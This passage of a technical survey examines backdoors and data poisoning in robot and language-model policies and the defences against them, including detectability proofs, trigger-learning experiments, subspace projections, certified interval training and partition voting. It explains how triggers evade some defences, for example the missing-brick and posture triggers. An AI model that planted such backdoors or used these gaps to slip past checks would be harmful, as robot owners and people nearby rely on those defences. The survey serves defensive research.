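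The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, because training doesn't naturally produce such a noisy model. A defender who normally receives models without this noise could treat the noise itself as suspicious, and the proof doesn't show that such a test would fail. The test would also flag harmless models with added noise, but a user might accept that.

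Bogdanov and colleagues do not need a noisy reference, and their result holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Their networks can be deep, but the first layer must be random and frozen, and it must compress n input numbers to m, where m is much smaller than n. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. A detector's advantage is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, this bound is 0.01, so a detector that sees equal numbers of clean and backdoored models would be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

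This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. It could make a policy fail to respond to a particular change in its input, but it wouldn't by itself let the attacker choose the robot's action.

### An attacker who can only supply data

None of these proofs covers an attacker who can only add demonstrations to someone else's dataset. That attacker can't choose the weights or the random numbers, and has to rely on the victim's training to create the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, citing the success of spectral methods on image classifiers. Those methods did poorly on most of the control policies described earlier, so their success on images is weak evidence that the same holds for robots.

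Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better argument. Suppose a secret rule V decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. The attacker uses V to label m training examples, and the victim trains on them. If the trained model responds to the right inputs, the training program has learned V from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same program and get an equally accurate copy of V. So if V is too hard for the defender to learn, the victim's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor never forms.

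Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 trigger examples. Accuracy is the share of inputs correctly classified as triggers or non-triggers, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position in a list of numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A rule based on a hard cryptographic problem | 50–51% | 48–51% |
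| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The defender did almost as well as the attacker on every rule that training could learn. But the defender was given examples of the trigger, which a robot's owner normally lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko got examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, though the defender often needed about three times as many examples. It mostly failed when the trigger combined ten pieces.

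The proof also assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels, so it probably doesn't cover the red patch in Car Racing, where every recorded action was correct. And it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

Still, the result is encouraging for someone investigating an accident. The attack on the SO-101 arm needed only three poisoned episodes. If a detector can learn the trigger from a similar number of examples, the owner might be able to build one from a few recordings of triggered runs.

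### Checking one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
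3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which gives a different output from f on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the allowed functions can label yes or no in every possible combination. The defender takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from them. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the learned functions' outputs on the suspect input. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the input is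 probably a trigger.

Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. An efficient way to learn a class of functions also gives an efficient way to defend it. But Christiano and colleagues prove that general computer circuits have no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions and a strong method of scrambling programs exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient run-time monitor can protect every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their proof.

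Looking inside the function provably works in at least one case, that of decision trees. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tree is not too large and ordinary inputs are uniformly random, the defender can detect a backdoor by counting the questions, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually requires an unusually long series.

A formula found by Thomas Read shows why this is hard to extend to other programs. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The clean version outputs 1 when x₃ and x₄ are both 1. The backdoored version is

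f* = (((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃

The two versions disagree only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The same pattern works for any number of inputs. With 30 inputs, the trigger is one input in about a billion, but each "and" or "or" still receives every combination of its own two inputs at least one time in eight, so no part of the formula is dormant and none receives an unusual combination when the trigger appears. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose a part that is almost always 0, but it is unclear how to do this for a neural network. The formula was written by hand, and training may never produce anything like it.

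The game is easier for defenders than a real attack in one way, because the trigger is chosen at random. The defender's guarantee would no longer hold if the attacker could choose the trigger, as the attackers who used mugs and arm postures did.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender could try to clean every model without first finding a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

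Their simplest method assumes that the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe output for an input x*, the defender picks two random ordinary inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on them, and extends the line through their outputs to x*. The defender repeats this many times and uses the median as the final output. This avoids running the model on x* itself, where the attacker may have corrupted the output. It works because the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, even if the attacker has corrupted its outputs on a few others.

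This method loses a lot of accuracy. For an input of n numbers, guaranteeing a final error of δ requires the model's ordinary error to be at most δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. A Car Racing image has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers, so the ordinary error would have to be about 550,000 times smaller than δ. The right steering action is also not close to a linear function of the pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, but a robot's task is unlikely to fit either.

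### A guarantee that depends on where the trigger lies

One defence of this type comes with a guarantee for control policies, although they are policies trained by reinforcement learning. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean each observation before the policy receives it. The defender collects observations without the trigger and finds the directions in which they vary, which form the "safe subspace". A projection P then removes everything outside it. If a trigger t lies entirely outside the safe subspace, then Pt = 0, and for any observation s

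P(s + t) = Ps + Pt = Ps

The policy receives the same input with or without the trigger. Bharti and colleagues prove that the cleaned policy's performance is within ε of the best possible if the number of clean interactions is on the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. With D = 28,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 2.8 trillion. The method can work with far less data. When Vyas and colleagues ran it on the game Breakout with 32,768 clean samples, it neutralised a white square in the corner of the screen.

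The projection failed against the missing-brick trigger. The agent's score did not recover at any sample size tested, and changing the number of directions in the safe subspace made little difference. Bricks disappear during normal play, so the pixels where they stood are among those that normally vary. The gap used as the trigger never occurs in a real game, but the projection doesn't test for that.

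An invented example with two bricks shows why. Each brick is recorded as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is gone, and the upper brick can disappear only after the lower one. Normal play then produces (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), with the upper brick listed first. These points vary in both directions, so the safe subspace is the whole plane, including (0, 1). That state never occurs in normal play, and an attacker can use it as the trigger.

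More clean data can't fix this, because the problem is the assumption about the trigger. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for software that controls mobile phone networks, makes the same assumption and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations. Robots often face triggers that violate that assumption, such as State Backdoor's posture trigger, because the arm's joints vary in the same directions during ordinary work.

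## How does certified training limit what one batch of data can do?

Certified training bounds how far tampered data can move the policy's weights, so it needs no assumption about the trigger. Training changes the weights in a series of small updates, each computed from one batch of examples. A defender can bound how much an attacker could change a single update, then track the effect through every later update.

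Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. While the network trains, AGT keeps an interval for each weight, which contains every value the weight could have had if an attacker within the poisoning budget had tampered with the data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe voting among many trained networks as the most popular way to get a guarantee against poisoning. AGT instead analyses a single training run.

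Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) developed a similar method in *FullCert* at about the same time. They warn that "certified training" often refers instead to training a network to withstand small changes to its inputs once it is in use. This training gives no guarantee against poisoned data.

### What the attacker can change

AGT covers two kinds of attacker. A bounded attacker can alter up to n training examples, moving each number in an observation by at most ε and each number in a recorded action by at most ν. An unbounded attacker can replace up to n examples with anything.

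The unbounded attacker is the better model for most attacks on robots. The red patch in Car Racing altered only nine pixels in a frame, but it altered them a lot. An ε large enough to cover that change would also let the bounded attacker repaint most of the image. The bounded attacker is a better model of subtle tampering, such as slightly shifting some of the recorded steering angles.

Both attackers know everything about the training run, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. They can't change either of these, or settings such as the learning rate. The guarantee therefore applies to one run with a fixed random seed.

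The defender has only a dataset that may already be poisoned, but the guarantee still holds because replacement is reversible. If an attacker produced this dataset by replacing n clean examples, then replacing those n examples again would restore the clean dataset. The intervals that AGT computes from the defender's data must therefore contain the weights that clean data would have produced.

### The algorithm step by step

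1. Give each weight θ its starting value, and set both ends of its interval, θ_L and θ_U, to the same value.
2. Take the next batch and update the weights as usual: average the examples' gradients, multiply by the learning rate α, and subtract the result.
3. For each example, bound the gradient that it could produce with any weights inside the current intervals. This accounts for tampering in earlier batches.
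4. Add the worst that the attacker could do by changing n examples in the current batch. This gives a lowest and a highest possible average gradient, Δ_L and Δ_U.
5. Update the interval: θ_L becomes θ_L − αΔ_U, and θ_U becomes θ_U − αΔ_L.
6. Repeat from step 2 until training ends, then return the weights and their intervals.

Step 3 uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input lies between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. AGT carries these ranges forward through the network to bound its output, then backward through the usual gradient calculation. A ReLU neuron, for example, passes a gradient back only when its input is positive. If the input's range includes zero, AGT multiplies the gradient by the range from 0 to 1.

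In step 4, the calculation for an unbounded attacker uses a limit κ on the size of any gradient. For a batch of b examples,

Δ_U = (1/b) × (sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ)

Suppose a batch has five examples, n is 1 and κ is 1. This is the first batch, so the intervals have no width yet, and the five gradients for one weight are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. Their average is 0.02. An attacker could raise the average as high as 0.32 by replacing the −0.5 with 1, or lower it as far as −0.30 by replacing the 0.6 with −1. If the weight starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.02, its new value is −0.0004 and its interval runs from −0.0064 to 0.0060.

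AGT does this calculation separately for each weight, and the worst examples to replace usually differ from one weight to the next. A real attacker has to choose one set of n examples for the whole network, so the intervals are valid but wider than necessary.

For a bounded attacker, AGT calculates how much the permitted changes could raise each example's gradient, then adds the n largest increases to the sum of the upper bounds.

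### Why the unbounded attacker requires clipping

An unbounded attacker could record an absurd action, such as turning a joint by a million degrees, to produce an enormous gradient. That single example could move a weight to almost any value, so no finite interval would be guaranteed to contain the weight. AGT prevents this with gradient clipping, which limits each entry of an example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 1, the gradient (0.3, −5, 40) becomes (0.3, −1, 1).

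Clipping each entry of the gradient separately changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. Training methods that protect privacy usually scale the whole gradient down instead, which preserves its direction. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) explain that they clip each entry separately because this works better with intervals.

The defender has to clip clean examples too, because they cannot tell which ones are poisoned. AGT can analyse training without clipping when the attacker is bounded, but a guarantee against an unbounded attacker applies only to a policy trained with clipping. A lower κ limits the attacker more tightly, but it may also weaken what the policy learns from rare demonstrations, since unfamiliar examples tend to produce large gradients.

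### From weights to actions

After training, the defender can calculate the range of actions the policy could output for a given observation with any weights inside the intervals. For a steering angle, this range is the certificate. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, AGT certifies the choice if its lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other action. A certified choice may still be a bad one, because the certificate shows only that poisoning could not have changed it.

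A robot could in principle make this check on every camera frame. If an attacker within the budget has planted a working backdoor, the range on a triggered frame must contain both the backdoored action and the action a clean policy would have chosen. AGT could not then certify the action, and the robot could stop without anyone recognising the trigger. But if its intervals are too wide, AGT may also fail to certify the action on many harmless frames.

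To certify a policy against unseen triggers, the defender also has to let the observation vary. For example, AGT can allow every pixel to change by a small amount while the weights vary within their intervals. This further widens the range of possible actions.

### How the intervals grow

Suppose the learning rate is 0.02, each batch has 10,000 examples, the attacker can replace 100 of them, and each example's gradient for a weight is clipped to between −1 and 1. Replacing an example changes its gradient by at most 2. The 100 replacements can therefore change the average gradient by at most 200/10,000 = 0.02, which shifts the weight by at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 in one update.

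Tampering also affects later updates, because the gradients depend on the weights. Suppose that the loss has a curvature of 1, so that raising the weight by 0.1 raises the average gradient by 0.1. If an attacker has pushed the weight up by d, the honest examples then pull it back by 0.02d at the next update. The largest true deviation therefore follows

d → 0.98d + 0.0004

and settles near 0.02, however long training lasts.

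Interval arithmetic misses this correction. The upper end of the new interval combines the highest possible weight with the lowest possible gradient, but that gradient occurs only when the weight is low. The half-width r of the interval therefore follows

r → 1.02r + 0.0004

After t updates, r is 0.02 × (1.02ᵗ − 1). Changing one sign makes r grow exponentially instead of settling down.

| Updates | Largest true deviation | Half-width of the interval |
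| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 0.020 | 7.6 |

The last figure assumes that clipping never limits the honest gradients, but clipping would start to slow the interval's growth after about 200 updates, because it keeps every gradient between −1 and 1. If most honest gradients are near zero, the half-width after 300 updates would be about 3. That interval is still useless, since it covers half the values that 300 clipped updates could reach.

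Even the bound after 100 updates is probably too wide. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, weights typically start at a size of around 0.03, so an uncertainty of 0.125 would leave the sign of most weights unknown. The bound can also grow much faster in a real network than in this example, because each gradient depends on many weights and the interval method adds up their worst-case effects.

For a general curvature h, the half-width is

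r = (2nκ / bh) × ((1 + αh)ᵗ − 1)

If n stays the same, a batch ten times larger makes the interval ten times narrower. Cutting the number of updates narrows it more, because t is in the exponent. Stopping after 150 updates instead of 300 lowers the half-width in the table from 7.6 to 0.37. AGT therefore works best with large batches and few epochs (passes through the data).

In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues show that the interval grows at every update for the same reason: subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. They recommend fewer updates and a lower learning rate, but a lower rate helps only if the defender doesn't compensate with more updates. In the example, 200 updates at a rate of 0.01 give a half-width of 0.126, almost the same as 100 updates at 0.02.

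Starting training close to the final weights also helps. On two-class tasks with simple shapes and handwritten digits, *FullCert* certified more predictions when the network had first learned from clean data. A robot's owner could therefore fine-tune a trusted base model for a few updates, though the guarantee would not cover a backdoor already in the base model.

Sosnin and colleagues used unusual training settings to limit the growth. For handwritten digits, they put all 60,000 training images into one batch and trained for three epochs, or three updates in total. For household electricity data, they used batches of 10,000 and trained for one epoch, or about 200 updates. Robot policies commonly train for tens of thousands of updates, on batches of a few hundred examples or fewer.

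Most robot policies are also trained with Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Sosnin and colleagues say AGT can handle such methods, but they describe it in detail only for plain gradient descent. Dividing by an interval that comes close to zero gives a very wide interval, so a simple extension to Adam could make the intervals grow even faster.

### A budget for each batch

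The budget n limits the number of poisoned examples in each batch, not in the whole dataset. With 200 batches and n = 100, AGT covers 20,000 poisoned examples if they are spread evenly across the batches, but it does not cover 101 if they all land in the same batch. A defender who does not know how the poisoned examples are spread has to set n to the total number they want guaranteed protection against.

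AGT can allow for an attack much stronger than the real one. If an attacker has poisoned 100 examples in total and they all land in one batch, the other batches are clean, but AGT still treats each of the 200 batches as if it contained 100 poisoned examples and widens the intervals every time.

This matters for robots because one poisoned episode supplies hundreds of examples. Suppose a dataset has 323 episodes of 460 frames each, and three episodes are poisoned. Then 1,380 of the 148,580 frames are poisoned. If the defender uses the frames in recording order, in batches of 10,000, all 1,380 could fall in one batch, so n would have to be 1,380.

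Shuffling the frames lowers this number. A batch would then contain about 93 poisoned frames on average, and fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would put more than 130 in any of the 15 batches. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests using this kind of statistical argument when the attacker doesn't know the order of the data. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

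A defender could avoid relying on chance by splitting each episode's frames evenly across batches. With 15 batches, every episode would contribute 30 or 31 frames to each, so three poisoned episodes could never supply more than 93 frames to a batch. Larger batches would then help less than the formula suggests, because doubling the batch size would also double the number of poisoned frames, leaving n/b at about 0.93%. The main benefit would be that a pass through the data takes half as many updates.

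The defender could also treat each episode as one example, averaging the gradients of its frames, clipping the average, and counting n in episodes. An attacker would then gain nothing by submitting an unusually long episode. In policies that predict overlapping chunks of actions, one altered action would also no longer count against the budget many times.

Frames from the other episodes also have to stay in the same batches when an attacker changes one episode. If the defender shuffles frames by their position in a list, replacing one episode with a longer one can move every later frame into a different batch. This breaks AGT's assumption of a fixed order, even though most frames are untouched. Giving each episode a fixed set of places in the list, and cutting it to fit, would solve this. Nobody seems to have tested these arrangements on robot demonstrations.

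### Computing cost

In theory, interval arithmetic roughly quadruples the computation needed to calculate gradients. Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as standard training, but their measurements vary more than this suggests.

| Data | Standard training, seconds per update | AGT, seconds per update | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household electricity use | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
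| Handwritten digits | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Driving images | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

Training a small policy would be practical even at the highest ratio. Memory could be a bigger problem for a VLA. AGT picks the worst examples separately for each weight, so it has to compare the batch's gradients for every weight. Keeping the 100 most extreme values at each end would mean storing 1.4 trillion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. A cruder bound could avoid this comparison by assuming that each replacement changes a gradient by the full 2κ, as in the example above, but the intervals would be wider.

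AGT can also use a version of CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output with straight-line functions instead of plain intervals. For a network with m layers of w neurons, this takes roughly m × w times as much computation, or 10,000 times as much for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. CROWN bounds are usually tighter for deep networks, but plain intervals can be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so Sosnin and colleagues calculate both and keep the tighter bound for each weight.

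### Depth and loss function

Deeper networks are harder to certify because each layer multiplies ranges that are already too wide. Sosnin and colleagues note that the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and they found weaker guarantees for wider networks too. Their large networks were therefore easier to certify when they fixed the earlier layers and trained only the last ones. A robot's owner could also fix the earlier layers, but a policy with a fixed vision system may learn less from new demonstrations.

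The loss function also affects how tight the bounds are. With squared error, which suits continuous actions such as steering angles, the gradient at the output is 2 × (predicted action − recorded action). Interval arithmetic gives tight bounds on this subtraction. Its bounds are much looser for the cross-entropy loss, which is used for policies that choose among several separate actions.

To see why, suppose a policy has five possible actions, as in Car Racing, and each action's score could be anything from −1 to 1. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Any one action's probability could be as high as 65%, if its own score is 1 and the other four are −1. Interval arithmetic allows all five actions to reach 65% at the same time, a total of 325%, although real probabilities add up to 100%. It then carries this error into every gradient.

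VLAs are built on transformers, which also use softmax in each attention layer. AGT's published tests cover fully connected and convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether the intervals in a transformer would stay narrow enough over even a few updates.

How much a change to a recorded action widens the bounds depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. In a two-class example, Sosnin and colleagues found that flipping five labels widened the bounds about as much as making small changes to the inputs of 200 examples. Flipping a label is a large change because it replaces one class with the other. When actions are continuous, a small change to a recorded action widens the bounds less than an equal change to the observation, because the recorded action enters only the backward calculation.

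### Tighter bounds from later methods

Later methods try to keep track of the connections that interval arithmetic loses. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, illustrate the loss with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 2, and its output is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂)

The first term can be as high as 2, and the sum in brackets can be as low as 0, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. But the first term is 2 only when x₁ is 2, where the sum in brackets is also 2, and the true maximum of the output is 0.

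MIBP-Cert describes each training update as a set of equations and constraints, then solves optimisation problems to find the exact range of every weight after that update. In the one-weight example above, this would account for the pull from honest examples, so the bound would settle near 0.02 instead of growing. The method solves two optimisation problems per weight at every update, so a policy with a million weights would need two million per update.

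MIBP-Cert also keeps only a separate range for each weight between updates, so it loses information about which combinations of weights can occur together. *Abstract Gradient Training* measured the effect of this on a model with ten weights. The model trained on 128 examples in 14 batches to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten ranges.

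| Calculation | Total width | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact for one batch at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact for five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact for the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each update exactly removed less than half of the interval width. Most of the improvement came from treating several updates as one problem, which preserves the connections between weights. When the researchers tried every possible label flip, at least one flip reached each end of each interval, so the bounds for the whole run were as tight as possible. Interval arithmetic had overstated the total width by a factor of 22 in a model with ten weights, after only 14 updates.

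*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack, the whole training run and the final test into one optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, so it gives both a certificate and an example of the damage. The set of poisoned examples is fixed for the whole run, so the attacker's budget applies to the dataset, whereas AGT sets a budget for each batch. A dataset budget would be a suitable model of an attacker who contributes a few episodes.

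So far the method has worked only for models with a single linear layer. On 100 points in two crescent-shaped groups, the program could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid but looser bound. Sosnin and colleagues explain how to add a trigger at test time, but they tested attacks that lower accuracy or disrupt training, not backdoors.

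On these small datasets, the earlier interval methods could not certify any test predictions. Those methods need large batches to dilute the poisoned examples, while the exact method is practical only for small datasets and very simple models. Robot policies are difficult for both because they have large networks and usually train for many updates on small batches.

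## What guarantees come from splitting the data or adding noise during training?

Interval methods lose precision because they track an attacker's influence through every training update. Two other approaches avoid this. One trains many policies on separate shares of the data, so a tampered item reaches only one of them, and then combines their outputs. The other adds random noise during training, so no single item can change the result much. Researchers have tested both on offline reinforcement learning, which, unlike imitation learning, also uses recorded rewards.

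### Separate policies that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the splitting method (DPA) for classifiers. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, it works like this:

1. Assign each training item to one of k shares with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from the item's own contents.
2. Train one policy on each share.
3. When the robot needs an action, give the observation to all k policies and count how many choose each action.
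4. Carry out the action with the most votes, and break ties by a fixed order.

Adding or removing one item changes one share, and therefore at most one policy. DPA's guarantee covers the worst case, in which the attacker controls that policy's output completely. The proof uses no details of the training process, so it holds for any number of updates, network depth or optimiser.

The proof requires that the share an item goes to depend only on the item itself, so that adding an item never moves the others. It also requires that training on the same share always produce the same policy. To meet the second condition, Levine and Feizi sort each share before training and fix the random seed. Exact repeatability takes more care with a VLA trained on several graphics processors, where small differences in the order of arithmetic can change the result.

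### From a vote to a certificate

Suppose 50 policies vote on a camera frame, and 34 choose "brake", 10 choose "gas" and 6 choose "left". The attacker does best by switching policies from "brake" to "gas", since each switch closes the gap of 24 votes by two. After 11 switches the vote is 23 to 21 and the robot still brakes. After 12 it is 22 to 22. The vote therefore tolerates 12 corrupted policies if "brake" wins ties against "gas", and 11 if it loses them. In general, the number tolerated is

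r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ is the winner's vote, n₂ is a rival's vote, and t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down, and the certificate is the smallest r over all rivals.

As with AGT, the guarantee holds even if the data are already poisoned. A robot could check r on every frame and stop if it is too low.

The certificate covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger does not work on a model trained without poison. The certified action is the one cleanly trained policies would choose with the trigger present, which could be a bad action. On the SO-101 arm, for example, the strange trigger word disrupted even an unpoisoned policy.

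Replacing an item counts as two changes. The hash depends on the item's contents, so it may put the new version in a different share, which changes the policies trained on both shares. A vote that tolerates 12 corrupted policies therefore tolerates only six replaced items. An owner could avoid the double count by assigning recordings to shares using something the attacker can't alter, such as a trusted serial number. For attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi similarly ignore the label when they assign an image to a share.

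### Split by episode

Robot data should be split by whole episodes, so that one poisoned episode can corrupt only one policy. Suppose the owner instead hashes every frame separately into 50 shares, and an attacker contributes one episode of 460 frames. Each share receives about nine of those frames, and the chance that a particular share receives none is about one in 11,000. That episode could therefore corrupt all 50 policies, while a vote among 50 can never tolerate more than 25 corrupted ones.

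Splitting by frame would probably produce more capable policies, since each would see part of almost every demonstration. But it gives no protection, because a poisoned demonstration would also reach almost every policy.

An attacker who contributes 20 bad episodes can still affect 20 policies. The owner could put all of a contributor's episodes into the same share, so that r counted dishonest contributors instead of episodes. This would work only if one person couldn't pose as several. The policies might also disagree more often, because each would have learned from fewer people.

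### The median for continuous actions

Voting works badly when actions are continuous, because two policies that turn a joint by 12.1 and 12.2 degrees practically agree but cast different votes. OpenVLA assigns each part of its action to one of 256 ranges, but votes for neighbouring ranges would still be counted as votes for different actions.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, take the median of the outputs instead. A single corrupted policy can move an average by any amount, but it can move the median only as far as the next value. Suppose seven policies propose turning a joint by 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 40 degrees:

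| Corrupted policies | Where the median can end up |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 to 13 |
| 2 | 10 to 14 |
| 3 | 9 to 40 |
| 4 | Anywhere |

When the outputs of an odd number T of policies are sorted, the median is at position m = (T + 1)/2. If r policies are corrupted and r is less than m, the median stays between the original outputs at positions m − r and m + r.

Hammoudeh and Lowd turn this into a vote by setting an upper limit on the action. Each policy's output counts as a vote of "within" or "over". If v outputs are within the limit, the median stays within it as long as no more than v − m policies are corrupted. With a limit of 14.5 degrees, six of the seven outputs are within it, so the median tolerates 6 − 4 = 2 corrupted policies. The same calculation works for a minimum, and if both limits are set, the median tolerates the smaller of the two numbers of corrupted policies.

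Their theorem covers a single number, while an arm's action usually has seven. An owner could take the median of each number separately, and all seven ranges would hold for the same r corrupted policies. But the combined action may be one that no policy proposed. If one policy shifts the gripper along the x-axis, a second along y and a third along z, the median in every direction is zero and the arm stays still. Even with a single number, if 26 policies steer left around an obstacle and 25 steer right, corrupting one policy can swing the median from left to right. The certified range would be wide in that case, so the robot could be set to stop when the range is wide.

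DPA assumes that one bad item is enough to take over a policy, which is often too pessimistic. Hammoudeh and Lowd test this by retraining each policy once for every item in its share, leaving that item out. If the output always stays within the limit, the attacker needs at least two items in that share to corrupt the policy. With 51 policies, of which 38 are within the limit, the basic method tolerates 38 − 26 = 12 tampered items. If each of the 38 takes two items to corrupt, the figure rises to 25.

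This check covers only deletions, but that suits an owner who fears that someone has added episodes, because deleting those episodes would recover the clean data. However, the check takes a lot of compute. For the 323 episodes on the SO-101 arm, the owner would have to train 323 extra policies and run all 374 policies on every frame.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on tables of data, such as house prices and weather records, so their results are weak evidence about robots. On data from 2,600 house sales, their best ensemble certified that half of its test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if 1% of the training data were corrupted. That ensemble used the leave-one-out check and let policies share some of their data.

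### Small shares make weak policies

Robot datasets are often small. This is what happens when an owner splits 50 demonstrations, assuming that all the policies agree:

| Policies | Demonstrations for each | Corrupted policies tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 1 | 24 or 25 |

The last row is unrealistic. A policy that has seen one demonstration will rarely complete a task, and 50 such policies will rarely agree. Levine and Feizi found this effect on images, with far more data:

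| Images | Shares | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on at least half of test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
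| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more shares gave a larger certificate on the digits, which are easy to learn, but a smaller one on the photographs and traffic signs, because the networks became so inaccurate that the vote gap shrank. Robot manipulation is probably more like the photographs.

Improving the voting method may not strengthen the guarantee much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean items to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned items in a dataset of N. Under this conjecture, a robot that needs ten demonstrations to learn a task could tolerate only around five bad ones in 50. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor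 of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificate by reusing each item in several networks, but Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the gain as slight, and it usually requires several times as many networks.

Learning from fewer demonstrations would help more. In the version of DPA for attackers who change only labels, all the networks use the same visual features, learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 50 shares, this raised the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 90.9%. A robot's owner might get a similar benefit by starting every policy from the same trusted base model and fine-tuning each on its own few demonstrations, although the certificate again wouldn't cover the base model.

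Training k policies, each on 1/k of the data, need not take much more compute than training one policy on all of it, but running all k takes much more than running one. At OpenVLA's speed of roughly 0.1 seconds per action, 50 policies run one after another would take about five seconds per action.

### COPA: voting over recorded episodes

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied DPA to offline reinforcement learning, splitting the data by episode, and compared three voting rules. PARL counts votes on the current frame only. TPARL adds up the votes from the last few frames, on the assumption that the right action seldom changes between frames. DPARL does the same but chooses the number of frames at each step to give the largest average gap in votes.

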